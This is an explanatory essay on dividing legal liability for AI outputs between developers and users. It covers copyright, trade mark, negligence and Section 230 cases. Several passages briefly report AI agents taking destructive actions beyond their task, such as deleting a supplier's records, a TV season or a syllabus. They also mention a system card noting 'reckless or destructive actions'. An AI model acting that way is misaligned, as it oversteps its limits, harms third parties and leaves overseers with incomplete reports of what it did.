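# Who Answers for AI Outputs: Dividing Responsibility Between Developer and User

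## What the developer decides, what the user decides, and what the law asks

Liability for AI outputs is the legal responsibility that people and companies bear when an artificial intelligence system causes harm, for example by copying a song, falsely accusing a firm or losing someone's files. Courts mostly decide such cases under older rules on copyright, defamation, negligence and defective products, which require a claimant to identify a person or company that is responsible. The candidates usually include at least the developer, which chose what the system learned from and what it refuses to do, and the user, who later typed the request.

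The developer is the company that trains a model and chooses its data, architecture and built-in safeguards. The deployer offers the model to others as a service or builds it into a product. One company often does both jobs, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues expect developers and deployers to divide responsibility between themselves by contract, since both are usually corporations that can negotiate. The user is the person or business that prompts the system or gives it a task. A third party is someone who neither built nor used the system but is harmed by its output or actions.

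The AI system is not on this list because it is not a legal person. It cannot be a defendant or pay anyone, even if many people would like to blame it. More than a third of the American mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues blamed it at first.

### How one output comes about

The developer first chooses the text, images and code the model will learn from, and decides what to filter out. Outsiders can see little of this. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the company's own web crawler, but none of the private datasets that Anthropic obtained from others. A songwriter could not tell from the summary whether the model had learned from a particular song. Users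 have a small part at this stage, because Anthropic may train on the chats of those who allow it or who send feedback.

Other developers disclose even less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two scores are not exactly comparable because the indicators and the set of companies had changed. Training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about, so a claimant who has to prove that a developer chose its data badly starts without the documents.

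Training then turns the data into a model. The High Court of England and Wales described this process in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a copyright and trade mark case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The model is a network governed by adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. As the network processes the data, training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the results closer to a target that the engineers have specified. The developer controls the data, the target and the architecture, but does not write the model's behaviour line by line. The experts on both sides agreed that engineers do not directly control everything the finished system does, and that much of their control is indirect, through the data. The user has no say in any of this. Some developers publish the weights, but nobody can tell by reading them what the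 model will do with a given request.

Safety training comes next. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes further training towards the values in a written "constitution". Anthropic also pays workers to choose between answers and to try to provoke bad ones. It keeps a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, for testing. Anthropic therefore decided how cautious to make the released model, and it can compare that model with the version without safeguards. Users can read the constitution and the card, but they cannot see the training examples and will not run the thousands of tests the developer uses to find what still goes wrong. In the June 2026 card for two related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes engaged in "reckless or destructive actions".

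The developer or deployer then adds filters and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's input. Filters are a separate choice from training. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology to the version for general release. Sometimes a problem can be addressed at either stage. According to the June card, Anthropic largely dealt with some child-safety weaknesses by editing the system prompt of its chat service, while it worked on fixing them in training for later models.

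Filters can also change what the user asked for. At the Getty trial, a witness for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said that its hosted service scanned prompts for celebrities' names and modified them where necessary. The service also checked each finished picture and replaced some with an error message. People who download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers don't use that service, and experts can alter the code or train the model further on their own data. Such a user has taken over some of the developer's work, and presumably some of the responsibility that goes with it.

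Users can see varying amounts of this layer. The index by Wan and colleagues covers whether a company discloses its default system prompt and whether users can see the intermediate text a model produces while working toward an answer. Some filters may leave no trace. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out a passage in the first version of the Fable 5 card about measures that, without notifying the user, made the model less effective at helping to build rival models. Anthropic soon revised that description.

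These decisions all come before the prompt and are called design choices here. The user decides what to put in the prompt, but how much control that gives was disputed at the Getty trial. Stability's lawyer first submitted that the user was completely in control, then conceded that this was an overstatement. The judge accepted expert evidence from Professor Farid that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control, but only up to a point. If a model was trained without any images of dogs, no prompt will make it produce one. Someone painting in Photoshop places every pixel, whereas the user of an image generator at some point pushes a button and loses control of the output.

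The user knows things the developer cannot know, such as what the task is for and whose files are on the server. A company that hosts the model at least receives the prompt, but if the model runs offline on the user's machine, the developer never sees the prompt.

The last factor is chance. Stable Diffusion starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. A language model typically picks each next token by a weighted random draw. The same prompt can therefore give two different results, and nobody chose either one. The developer can still estimate the risk better than the user can, because the developer can run a prompt ten thousand times and count the bad results, while the user sees only one result.

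What the user can do about a bad result depends on whether it is an answer or an action. A careful reader can discard a chatbot's bad answer before anyone uses it. An AI agent carries out tasks through software tools, so it may complete an action before anyone has looked at it. ("Agent" here does not have its legal meaning of a person with authority to act for another.)

### The file-deletion case

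Suppose a business gives an AI agent access to a server that also holds a supplier's records, and tells it to free up storage. The agent deletes the supplier's records along with other old files and reports that the job is done. The supplier loses $100,000 in missed orders and the cost of reconstructing its data.

The developer runs the service, so it is also the deployer. It could have made the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything, but did not. The business gave a vague instruction that did not say which files mattered or that some belonged to someone else. Neither party meant any harm. The supplier, a third party, has no contract with the developer.

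The case is a simpler version of a scenario that Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors, in which a restaurant owner asks an agent to fix a slow website and the agent wipes an electronics shop's data from a shared server. Similar losses have been reported. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. A month later the same site published *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In both stories the people who lost their work seem to have been on the user's side. The supplier, by contrast, had no part in the decision to use an agent. That makes its claim simpler in one respect, but leaves open whom it should sue.

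### Attribution, fault and strict liability

Attribution is the legal decision that an output or act counts as a particular party's own. The software deleted the records, but software cannot be a defendant, so a court has to treat the deletion as the act of the business, the developer, both or neither. Sometimes a relationship is enough for attribution. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for an employee's wrongs at work even if the employer did nothing careless. It is debatable whether an AI agent is enough like an employee for the same rule to apply.

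In other cases, the law does not attribute what someone does through a service to the company that runs it. An intermediary, meaning a service that carries or hosts other people's content, is partly shielded from liability for that content. Trade mark law has a related idea, which the High Court of England and Wales explained using earlier European cases. Google sold advertisers the right to show advertisements when people searched for certain words, including other firms' trade marks. The EU's Court of Justice held that the advertisers were using the marks and Google was not, because it had only created the technical conditions for that use. Amazon likewise did not use a perfume brand's mark merely by storing bottles for an independent seller. AI companies would like to be treated the same way, but the obvious difficulty is that their models generate the output, whereas Amazon only stored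 perfume that someone else had made.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Nguyen and colleagues reduced it to three tests for their mock jurors, using the example of a surgeon who does not wash his hands before an operation and whose patient then dies of an infection. The surgeon showed a lack of care, because a careful surgeon would have washed. His failure meets the "but-for" test of causation, because the patient would not have developed the infection if he had washed. The infection was also foreseeable, because a reasonable observer could expect that risk when any surgeon operates with unwashed hands, even if this surgeon never thought of it.

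In the file-deletion case, causation can be harder to establish than it looks, because it depends on what the business would have done with a confirmation step. If its employee would have clicked "yes" without reading, leaving the step out did not cause the loss. Foreseeability looks harder for the developer to contest, at least if the developer has published a warning about destructive actions.

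Under strict liability, the injured party does not have to show that anyone was careless, but still has to prove the harm and its cause, and in product cases usually a defect too. One classic reason for it, which Nguyen and colleagues take from a 1944 opinion by a California judge, is that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread the cost over all its customers. Strict liability also has a practical attraction for AI, because proof of carelessness tends to be in the developer's internal records, which outsiders cannot see.

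### How much care is enough: the Hand formula

"Reasonable care" is vague, and the best-known attempt to make it precise comes from *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, two men on another job badly readjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge at a pier in New York Harbor. The barge drifted off and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the man in charge had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The barge's owner sued, and the court had to decide whether the owner had itself been careless.

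Judge Learned Hand answered that the duty to take a precaution depends on three variables. They are the probability P that the accident will happen, the gravity L of the loss if it does, and the burden B of the precaution. A party that leaves the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L

so that a precaution is due whenever it costs less than the expected loss that it would avert. The variables move with the circumstances. In a storm or a crowded harbour P is higher. B includes more than money, and Hand remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court went no further than it had to, holding only that in that busy harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse. The owner's recovery for the sinking shrank accordingly. The formula thus applied from the start to the injured party as well as to the party that caused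 the injury.

To apply the negligence test to the file-deletion case with invented numbers, suppose that one storage-clearing task in 5,000 ends in a loss of $100,000, which is an expected loss of $20 per task. A confirmation step might cost 50 cents per task, mostly in the user's time, and might prevent only half of the accidents because people click through such screens. The step would avert $10 of expected loss for 50 cents, so the developer was negligent to leave it out. If the true accident rate is one in a million, the step would avert only 5 cents, and the developer was right to leave it out. A clearer instruction might cost the business a dollar's worth of an employee's time. At the higher accident rate, the business could easily be negligent as well.

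The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate, and no single party has all of them. The developer can best estimate P because it can test the agent and see how it behaves across many customers. The business is more likely to know L because it knows what is on the server. A court depends on others to supply both figures.

The supplier's claim raises three questions. The first is whose act the deletion was. The second, if more than one party must answer for it, is what share of the $100,000 each pays. The third is which party the answers will prompt to protect the next server, the developer by adding a confirmation step or the business by writing a better instruction.

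## Training data against the prompt: the copyright and trade mark rulings

Trade mark and copyright disputes are where courts have most directly faced the question of whose act an AI output is. The AI company argues that the user made the offending picture or text by asking for it. The rights owner replies that it came out of training data the company chose. Courts have sided with the owners on this point in three first-instance rulings, one in London and two from the same court in Munich. A fourth case is before the EU's Court of Justice, which has held a hearing but not yet decided.

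### A watermark that nobody wanted

In the London case, Getty Images sued Stability AI. Getty licenses photographs, and every picture on its websites carries a watermark until a customer pays. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim over copied photographs because Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced them. Stability's model, Stable Diffusion, sometimes generated pictures with a Getty Images or iStock watermark, often distorted, and Getty kept its claim that this infringed its trade marks.

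Only someone who "uses" a sign in trade can infringe a trade mark. The High Court of England and Wales took the meaning of that word from the EU's Court of Justice, which requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the act, because only a person with control can stop the use. Stability relied on four of the EU court's judgments, including *Google France* and *Coty*, the Google and Amazon cases already described. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the court held that the sellers, not eBay, used the marks in offers on its marketplace. In *Daimler*, it held that a former authorised Mercedes-Benz dealer was not using the mark in old online advertisements that a website kept up against his instructions.

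Stability argued that it should be treated the same way, with its users in the position of the advertisers and sellers. The judge, Joanna Smith, preferred Getty's account. Stability had trained the model and could have filtered the watermarked pictures out of the data. It then offered the model to the public, so an output with a watermark was Stability's own commercial communication.

Stability's main answer was the argument, already described, that the user is in control. The judge accepted Professor Farid's evidence on the limits of prompting, and also his point that users have no say over any guardrails on prompts and finished pictures. From version 2 onward, Stability had deliberately chosen what went into the dataset and which filters to apply to it. It had also written the code that people download to run those versions at home. The judge considered that this went beyond creating the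 technical conditions for someone else to use a sign.

Getty had favourable facts. Both sides agreed that no customer wants a watermark, because it makes the picture useless for most purposes. A user who doesn't want a watermark and cannot tell when one will appear can hardly control it. The experts agreed that the watermarks appeared because the training pictures had them. Getty's lawyer asked one of the experts, Professor Brox, if Stability had presumably failed to remove such pictures from the data, and he answered, "Yes; that is my guess." Stability's terms made users wholly responsible for their images, but this did not help Stability, since such a term does not change who in fact controls the images.

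The judge returned to the user's wishes when she considered how an average customer would understand the watermark. Stability pointed to a concession by Getty's lawyers that users who prompt for child abuse images commit the crime, and Stability does not. She agreed, but said that those users seek the image, whereas a watermark can appear when the user never sought one. Stability also argued that anyone who typed "news photo" was using the model outside its stated purpose. She replied that out-of-scope use is not misuse, and that such a user would still not feel responsible for the watermark. These passages concern what customers would think, which is a different legal test from control, but they suggest that she might have been less sympathetic to a user who had wanted the offending feature.

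The ruling was narrower than its reasoning and depended on the model version and how Stability had offered it. Stability was responsible for version 2 and two later models, SD XL and version 1.6, whether people used its own services or downloaded the model. The position was more complicated for the older version 1, which grew out of university research. Stability was responsible for that version where it had offered it through its developer platform or, in the case of version 1.4, through its website DreamStudio. By offering those releases, it also took responsibility for their training data, which matters to any deployer that builds a service on another company's model.

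Control alone was also not enough to establish liability. Getty needed evidence of watermarks on pictures that real users in the United Kingdom had generated. It had none for SD XL and version 1.6, so its claim over those models failed. It won only in part, on watermarks from earlier versions.

### Song lyrics and control over the act

The user in the Munich case did want the offending content. GEMA, the German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. It was undisputed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics of a named song and then, where necessary, for the chorus or a verse. They had switched off web search for the customised chatbots they used, and the chatbot did not look anything up. It produced altered but recognisable versions. LG München I's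 *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), generally known as *GEMA v OpenAI*, is the resulting judgment of 11 November 2025. ("LG" stands for *Landgericht*, a regional court.)

The court found two separate infringements. The model contained copies of the lyrics, because it had memorised them in its parameters. Each answer made another copy, and OpenAI argued that users were responsible for those copies.

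To decide who made a copy, Germany's Federal Court of Justice borrows a distinction from criminal law between the person who commits an offence and those who only take part in it. The person who commits it has *Tatherrschaft*, roughly "control over the act". LG München I held that OpenAI had this control because it operated the models, had selected the lyrics as training data, and was responsible for the architecture and the memorisation. The user had merely triggered the copying and so was not the one who made the copy.

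The court added that a company could lose control to a user who "provokes" the output. It did not say what provoking involves, because simple questions like GEMA's clearly fell short of it. The questions may have been less simple than they sound, because for some tests the lawyers had set up customised chatbots with standing instructions describing an expert that knows every song lyric and can reproduce it correctly and in full. The court still found that the prompts specified no content. If that is right, a user can ask for the protected text by name and tell the system to be good at reciting it without provoking the output.

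OpenAI compared its models to an internet radio recorder and an online marketplace. German courts treat the listener who records a programme as the one who makes the copy, and a marketplace operator is not responsible for the content of sellers' offers. The court rejected both comparisons because OpenAI had shaped the content of its models. The recorder is the closer comparison, but a listener has to find a station that plays the song, whereas OpenAI's model already contained the lyrics.

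Who counted as the copier may also have decided whether anyone had broken the law. German law lets a natural person make some copies for private use. If the user had been the copier, someone who wanted to sing along at home might have had a defence under this rule, but OpenAI, as a company, could not use it.

GEMA also relied on the right to communicate a work to the public, which is tested under EU law. A mere intermediary infringes that right only if it meets further conditions, such as playing a central role and acting deliberately. OpenAI argued that these conditions should apply to it, but the court held that it communicated the lyrics directly. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that the answers varied by chance, because giving the public the means to call up the lyrics was enough.

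The court noted that researchers have no complete method of stopping a model from repeating memorised text, but it still held OpenAI liable. OpenAI must stop the infringement. It also owes damages because it had known about memorisation since 2021 or earlier and was therefore at least negligent. Its appeal is registered at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### One song in 176 attempts

The same chamber took up the subject again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose service generates recorded songs. For each of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s". They gave no other instructions about the music. The judges recognised the original melodies and harmonies in the songs the service returned.

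GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno counted 338 attempts in all and said that GEMA had forced the result. It argued that the full lyrics fix the number of syllables and the stresses, and therefore much of the rhythm and melody. It also said that people do not normally use the service that way.

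LG München I (2026) kept the test of control over the act and made it more precise. The prompts were simple and "open-ended" (*ergebnisoffen*), so they did not dictate the musical result. Repeating them made no difference, because the input and the model's parameters stayed the same, and so did the probabilities from which each song was drawn. The court contrasted this with a user who keeps changing the instructions and steers the output through suggestive or evaluative comments. This is the most specific description so far of how a user might provoke an output.

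It is correct that drawing again from the same distribution does not steer the next draw, but repeated draws do raise the chance of eventually getting the song. If one attempt in a hundred produces a recognisable copy, the probability of at least one copy in 176 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>176</sup>, or about 83%. Whoever makes those attempts also chooses which result to keep. GEMA maintained that its other attempts infringed too and that it had picked the clearest example. The judges thought that even one copy in 176 attempts would be enough for a communication to the public, given that the service had 2.2 million visitors in one month.

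The court also rejected Suno's complaint about unnatural use. It cited online tutorials on making cover versions by entering famous lyrics as evidence that Suno could expect users to do this. It denied Suno the protection that EU law gives to hosts of other people's content, because the songs were Suno's own information.

The court applied American copyright law to the claim about training because Suno had trained the model in the United States. It remarked that American law would also treat the outputs as Suno's direct infringement, though an American court need not agree with the German court's reading. The published judgment includes no mention of an appeal and is not described as final. GEMA may have the result printed in a newspaper at Suno's expense only once the judgment is final.

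### A chatbot that looks up the news

Both Munich cases depend on what a model memorised. Many chatbots now also fetch web pages while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The offending text can then come from a page that was not in the training data.

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher says that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced articles from the publisher's websites between June 2023 and May 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). EU law gives press publishers their own right over the online use of their publications. A court near Budapest asked the EU court four questions. The last is whether the chatbot's provider is the one who reproduces a press publication when a user's instruction matches the publication's text or refers to it, and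 the chatbot's answer displays some or all of that publication.

IP Stars, an intellectual property guide, asked more simply whether the provider is liable for an output generated on the user's instructions, and thought the answer might depend on what the user was trying to get. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, said the facts in the reference were unclear and urged caution.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, delivered his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he observed that nothing supports the assumption that Google used the publisher's articles to train its models. He advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training, and treated the use of the chatbot as the relevant part of the case.

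Gemini answers that let readers skip the original article can infringe press rights, and so can scraping past a paywall, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). An answer does not infringe merely by reporting the same news, because anyone may repeat facts.

The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес (2026) reported in *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* that the provider is responsible if this kind of use is built into its business model, or if it did not take suitable measures to prevent it.

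The part about the business model resembles the Munich approach, because it looks at how the company designed the service. The part about suitable measures is closer to negligence. A provider that had not built its business on such answers and had installed good filters might avoid responsibility even when the prompt was simple. In Munich, Suno also pointed to its lyrics filters and its procedure for removing songs, but the court still held it responsible. GEMA said Suno added the filters only after it had sued. If the judges follow Szpunar, prevention could count for more, at least for press publishers' rights. The judgment may also influence the OpenAI appeal, since communication to the public is a matter of EU law.

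Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, reported that Szpunar had suggested at the hearing looking at the whole chain of events, from training to output, to determine where the damage occurred. Google's counsel replied that copyright consists of separate rights, so a court has to examine each act on its own. Guadamuz agreed with counsel, comparing a model to someone who reads a book in one country and recites it from memory in another. He feared that courts would find copying in an output merely because there had been copying in training.

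Szpunar's opinion deals with training and the chatbot's answers in separate parts. The London and Munich courts did use training to decide who was responsible for the output, a smaller step than the one Guadamuz feared. They first established that the output contained a watermark or a recognisable song before asking how it had got there.

### Detailed prompts, uploaded texts and downloaded models

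The three decided cases are consistent with one test, though no court has stated it in these words. The output counts as the company's if the unlawful part came from data, training or settings that the company chose, and the user neither supplied that part nor steered the system towards it.

The courts would probably disagree about a user who wants the unlawful part of an output. The London judge relied heavily on the fact that nobody wants a watermark, so a London court might well hesitate to hold the developer responsible when a user asks for a song and gets it. In Munich, the user asked for the lyrics by name, and the court still did not treat the user as the copier. The London ruling also concerned the use of a trade mark, which is a different legal question from making a copy.

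**A detailed prompt.** The Suno ruling suggests that responsibility depends on how much detail the prompt gives about the protected element. This is more specific than Professor Farid's view of detailed prompts, which suggests that responsibility might shift gradually as prompts get longer. GEMA's prompts contained the complete lyrics but were still open-ended, because GEMA was suing over the music, which the prompts did not specify. A user who describes a melody interval by interval, or listens to each version and asks for a chorus closer to the original, is much nearer to provoking the copy. The court did not say how many such corrections it takes.

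If a user's corrections work only because the model has memorised the song, both the company and the user have contributed to the copy. The Munich test does not divide responsibility well in that situation, because it depends on whether the company still has control or has lost it to the user.

Suppose a user pastes a newspaper article into a chatbot and asks for it back with the spelling corrected. The user supplied the protected text, so it doesn't matter whether the developer trained on that newspaper. On the reasoning of the three rulings, the provider looks much more like the maker of the radio recorder, though none of them decides the point. The Hungarian court's question covers an instruction that matches the text of an article, and on Szpunar's approach a court would still have to consider the provider's business model and precautions. For example, a service advertised as a way to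 remove the paywall from pasted links could not claim that it was only correcting spelling.

Suno's service accepts uploaded recordings as well as lyrics. GEMA did not upload any recordings, which was probably wise, because a song based on an uploaded recording would have been poor evidence of what the model had memorised.

**A downloaded model.** The London judge accepted that Stability has less control over people who run Stable Diffusion at home and can modify it than over customers of its hosted service, but found that it had enough control where it had trained the version from scratch. That seems right for a watermark that was in the original data. The same conclusion would be hard to defend if a user trained the downloaded model on a thousand pictures of a cartoon character and then generated the character.

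The Munich rulings are harder to apply to downloaded models. OpenAI and Suno both ran the service that produced the output, and German law attributes a copy to the person who technically brings it about. If the model runs on a home computer, that person might be the user. But the Munich court treats a memorised song as a copy inside the model, so a developer who publishes the weights could still infringe before anyone types a prompt. In London, Getty succeeded on the question of control without arguing that Stable Diffusion stores copies of its photographs.

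### Is a general tool being treated as an author?

OpenAI also objected more broadly that it supplies a general-purpose tool. A chatbot can write a tax letter, a poem or a shopping list, and the developer doesn't know which until the user asks. OpenAI said courts should therefore limit its liability, as they have for search engines and platforms. Suno made a related argument, calling the prompt a necessary condition of every output.

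Suno is right that there would have been no song without the prompt, but the output would not have been a recognisable song without the training data. Since both causes pass the but-for test, a court has to choose between them on some other ground. The Munich court chose the training data because it explains the song's content.

It answered OpenAI that the special rules for search engines and platforms exist to extend liability to companies that are only indirectly involved, so a company that infringes directly cannot use them to reduce its own liability. This answer is good only if one already accepts that OpenAI acted directly, which was the point in dispute.

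The objection is stronger for defences. German law allows quotation to discuss a work, and pastiche, which engages artistically with an existing work. LG München I held that a model can do neither, because it cannot engage intellectually with a text and has no personality to express. OpenAI was therefore held responsible for the lyrics much as a person who had written them out would be, but it could not rely on an artistic purpose as a person could. The court noted that GEMA's simple prompts had no artistic content. A later court might view a prompt more favourably if the user intended a real parody, though it is unclear how the company could rely on the user's purpose.

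Still, these rulings do not make the companies authors. A printer who runs off unlicensed copies of a novel is liable without having written it. OpenAI and Suno are in a comparable position when a model reproduces a song it has memorised, and the model's other uses are a weak excuse. The comparison fails when a model has memorised nothing and a user's own description leads it to produce something that happens to resemble a protected work. In that case the developer has supplied only a general ability to write or draw, and the rulings give little reason to hold the developer responsible.

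## Platform law: hosting what users post against designing what they meet

In Munich, OpenAI asked for the lenient treatment that courts give search engines and platforms. That treatment depends on separating what a service does itself from what its users post. The United States has the strongest version. In 1995 a New York court decided that Prodigy, an online service that removed some offensive messages from its boards, was responsible as a publisher for the messages it left up. A service that never looked at its boards would have been safer. Congress disliked that result and passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996.

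### "In whole or in part"

Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Almost any website or app is an interactive computer service, so most disputes are about the word "another". *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same text, and if one of them is the service, it has no immunity for that text.

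Someone defamed in a forum post can sue the person who wrote it but usually not the forum, even if the forum read a complaint and left the post up. But Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so it would not have helped OpenAI or Suno if a songwriter had sued them in the United States over copied lyrics.

### Required answers and a blank text box

"Development" could mean almost anything, since a website does something to every post just by laying it out on a page. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, narrowed the word in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. Before using it, they had to select from drop-down menus their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, along with what they wanted in a roommate on the same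 points. Two fair housing groups argued that this broke housing discrimination laws.

The judges voted 8–3 against the site but denied it immunity for only some of its activities (Eric Goldman, *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc*, 2008). Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The menus met this test because the site had written both the questions and the permitted answers, and shut out anyone who did not choose one. Some users also wrote discriminatory comments in a blank box on the profile form. The site kept its immunity for those comments because it published them as written and had not asked for anything unlawful. WILMap, a Stanford database of laws on intermediaries, also highlights this contrast between the menus and the free-form box.

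Under this test, immunity depends on the source of whatever makes the content unlawful. Kozinski gave the example of a website that edits a user's post. The website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling or shortens the text, even if the post is libellous, but loses it if it removes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a work of art, because it has then contributed to the libel.

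Roommates.com won in the end, because the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012 that the housing laws do not apply to a person's choice of roommate. When a service loses its immunity, the claimant still has to prove that it did something unlawful.

### The speed filter

Section 230 made it nearly hopeless to sue a platform over what its users had posted, so some claimants sued over how the platform was built. The leading case began with a car crash that killed three young men in Wisconsin in May 2017. Their car reached 123 miles per hour before it ran off the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, a passenger had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed on a photo or video. Snapchat also gave users trophies without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles per hour would win one.

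The parents of two of the dead sued Snap, the app's owner, for negligent design. They said Snap knew or should have known about the danger from news articles, an online petition and at least three earlier accidents. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Wardlaw.

The court looked at the duty Snap had allegedly broken. A publisher reviews and edits other people's material and decides whether to publish it, while a manufacturer must design a product that does not pose an unreasonable risk of injury. The parents relied on the manufacturer's duty, which Snap could have met without altering anything its users posted, for example by disabling the filter in a fast-moving car. Snap replied that the filter mattered only because users could send each other the pictures. The court answered that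 although publishing is a but-for cause of nearly everything an internet publishing business does, not every claim against such a business is a claim about publishing. Section 230 did still bar the parents from blaming Snap for showing the young men other users' pictures of dangerous driving.

The judges ruled at an early procedural stage, when they had to assume that the allegations were true, and did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash. Eric Goldman's blog post *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (2021) considered two readings of the ruling. On the broad reading, Section 230 never applies to design-defect claims. On the narrow reading, which Goldman thought more likely, it still applies when the alleged defect produces third-party content, as it would in most lawsuits.

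### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

A recommendation algorithm is a harder case than a speed filter because it only selects and arranges other people's posts. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on her For You Page, the feed that the app selects for each user. Her mother sued, and in August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed claims based on the recommendation to go ahead.

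The Third Circuit reasoned that Section 230 protects a service only against claims over someone else's expression. The Supreme Court had recently observed that platforms engage in their own First Amendment-protected speech when they compile other people's posts. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, quotes the Third Circuit's conclusion that this "amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too". The argument has some force, since a platform that claims a speaker's constitutional rights cannot easily deny that it is speaking.

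Every feed has to put posts in some order, so if choosing the order makes a platform the speaker, Section 230 protects very little. Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, thought the wrong company was being held liable. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agreed with the result but would have reached it by looking at TikTok's design. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit treated a website's recommendations as tools for other people's content, so Section 230's protection may depend on where the claimant sues.

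In a footnote, the Third Circuit stressed that TikTok had shown Nylah the video without a specific request from her. If she had found it through the search function, TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's videos. A chatbot normally responds only to requests, so its developer could cite this footnote in its defence, but the comparison with search works only if someone else wrote the answer.

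### The addiction trials

Thousands of claimants have since used the design argument against social media companies. They say that features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, made children use the apps compulsively and damaged their mental health. In the first of these cases to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed appeals in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

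Meta had asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports its argument that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms. This argument is better than Snap's because autoplay would hook very few people if the videos were dull, while the Speed Filter was dangerous whatever the picture showed and whether or not the user sent it. K.G.M.'s lawyers can answer that the same videos do less harm in an app that stops after each one, which is a claim about the design. The appeal may show how far *Lemmon*'s reasoning extends, though a California state court does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

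New Mexico's case against Meta relied partly on the company's statements about its own safety, which are hardly information from another provider. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the platforms, including better age checks and limits on how chatbots interact with children. Meta said it would appeal (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026).

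Most of the other prominent cases have settled. In August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to end claims by 47 states and other jurisdictions. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) lists the design changes Meta accepted, including a hard cap on children's daily use and no push notifications during weekday school hours. In Los Angeles, a second trial planned for July never took place, and by early November Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube had all settled with the two teenagers in the next trial.

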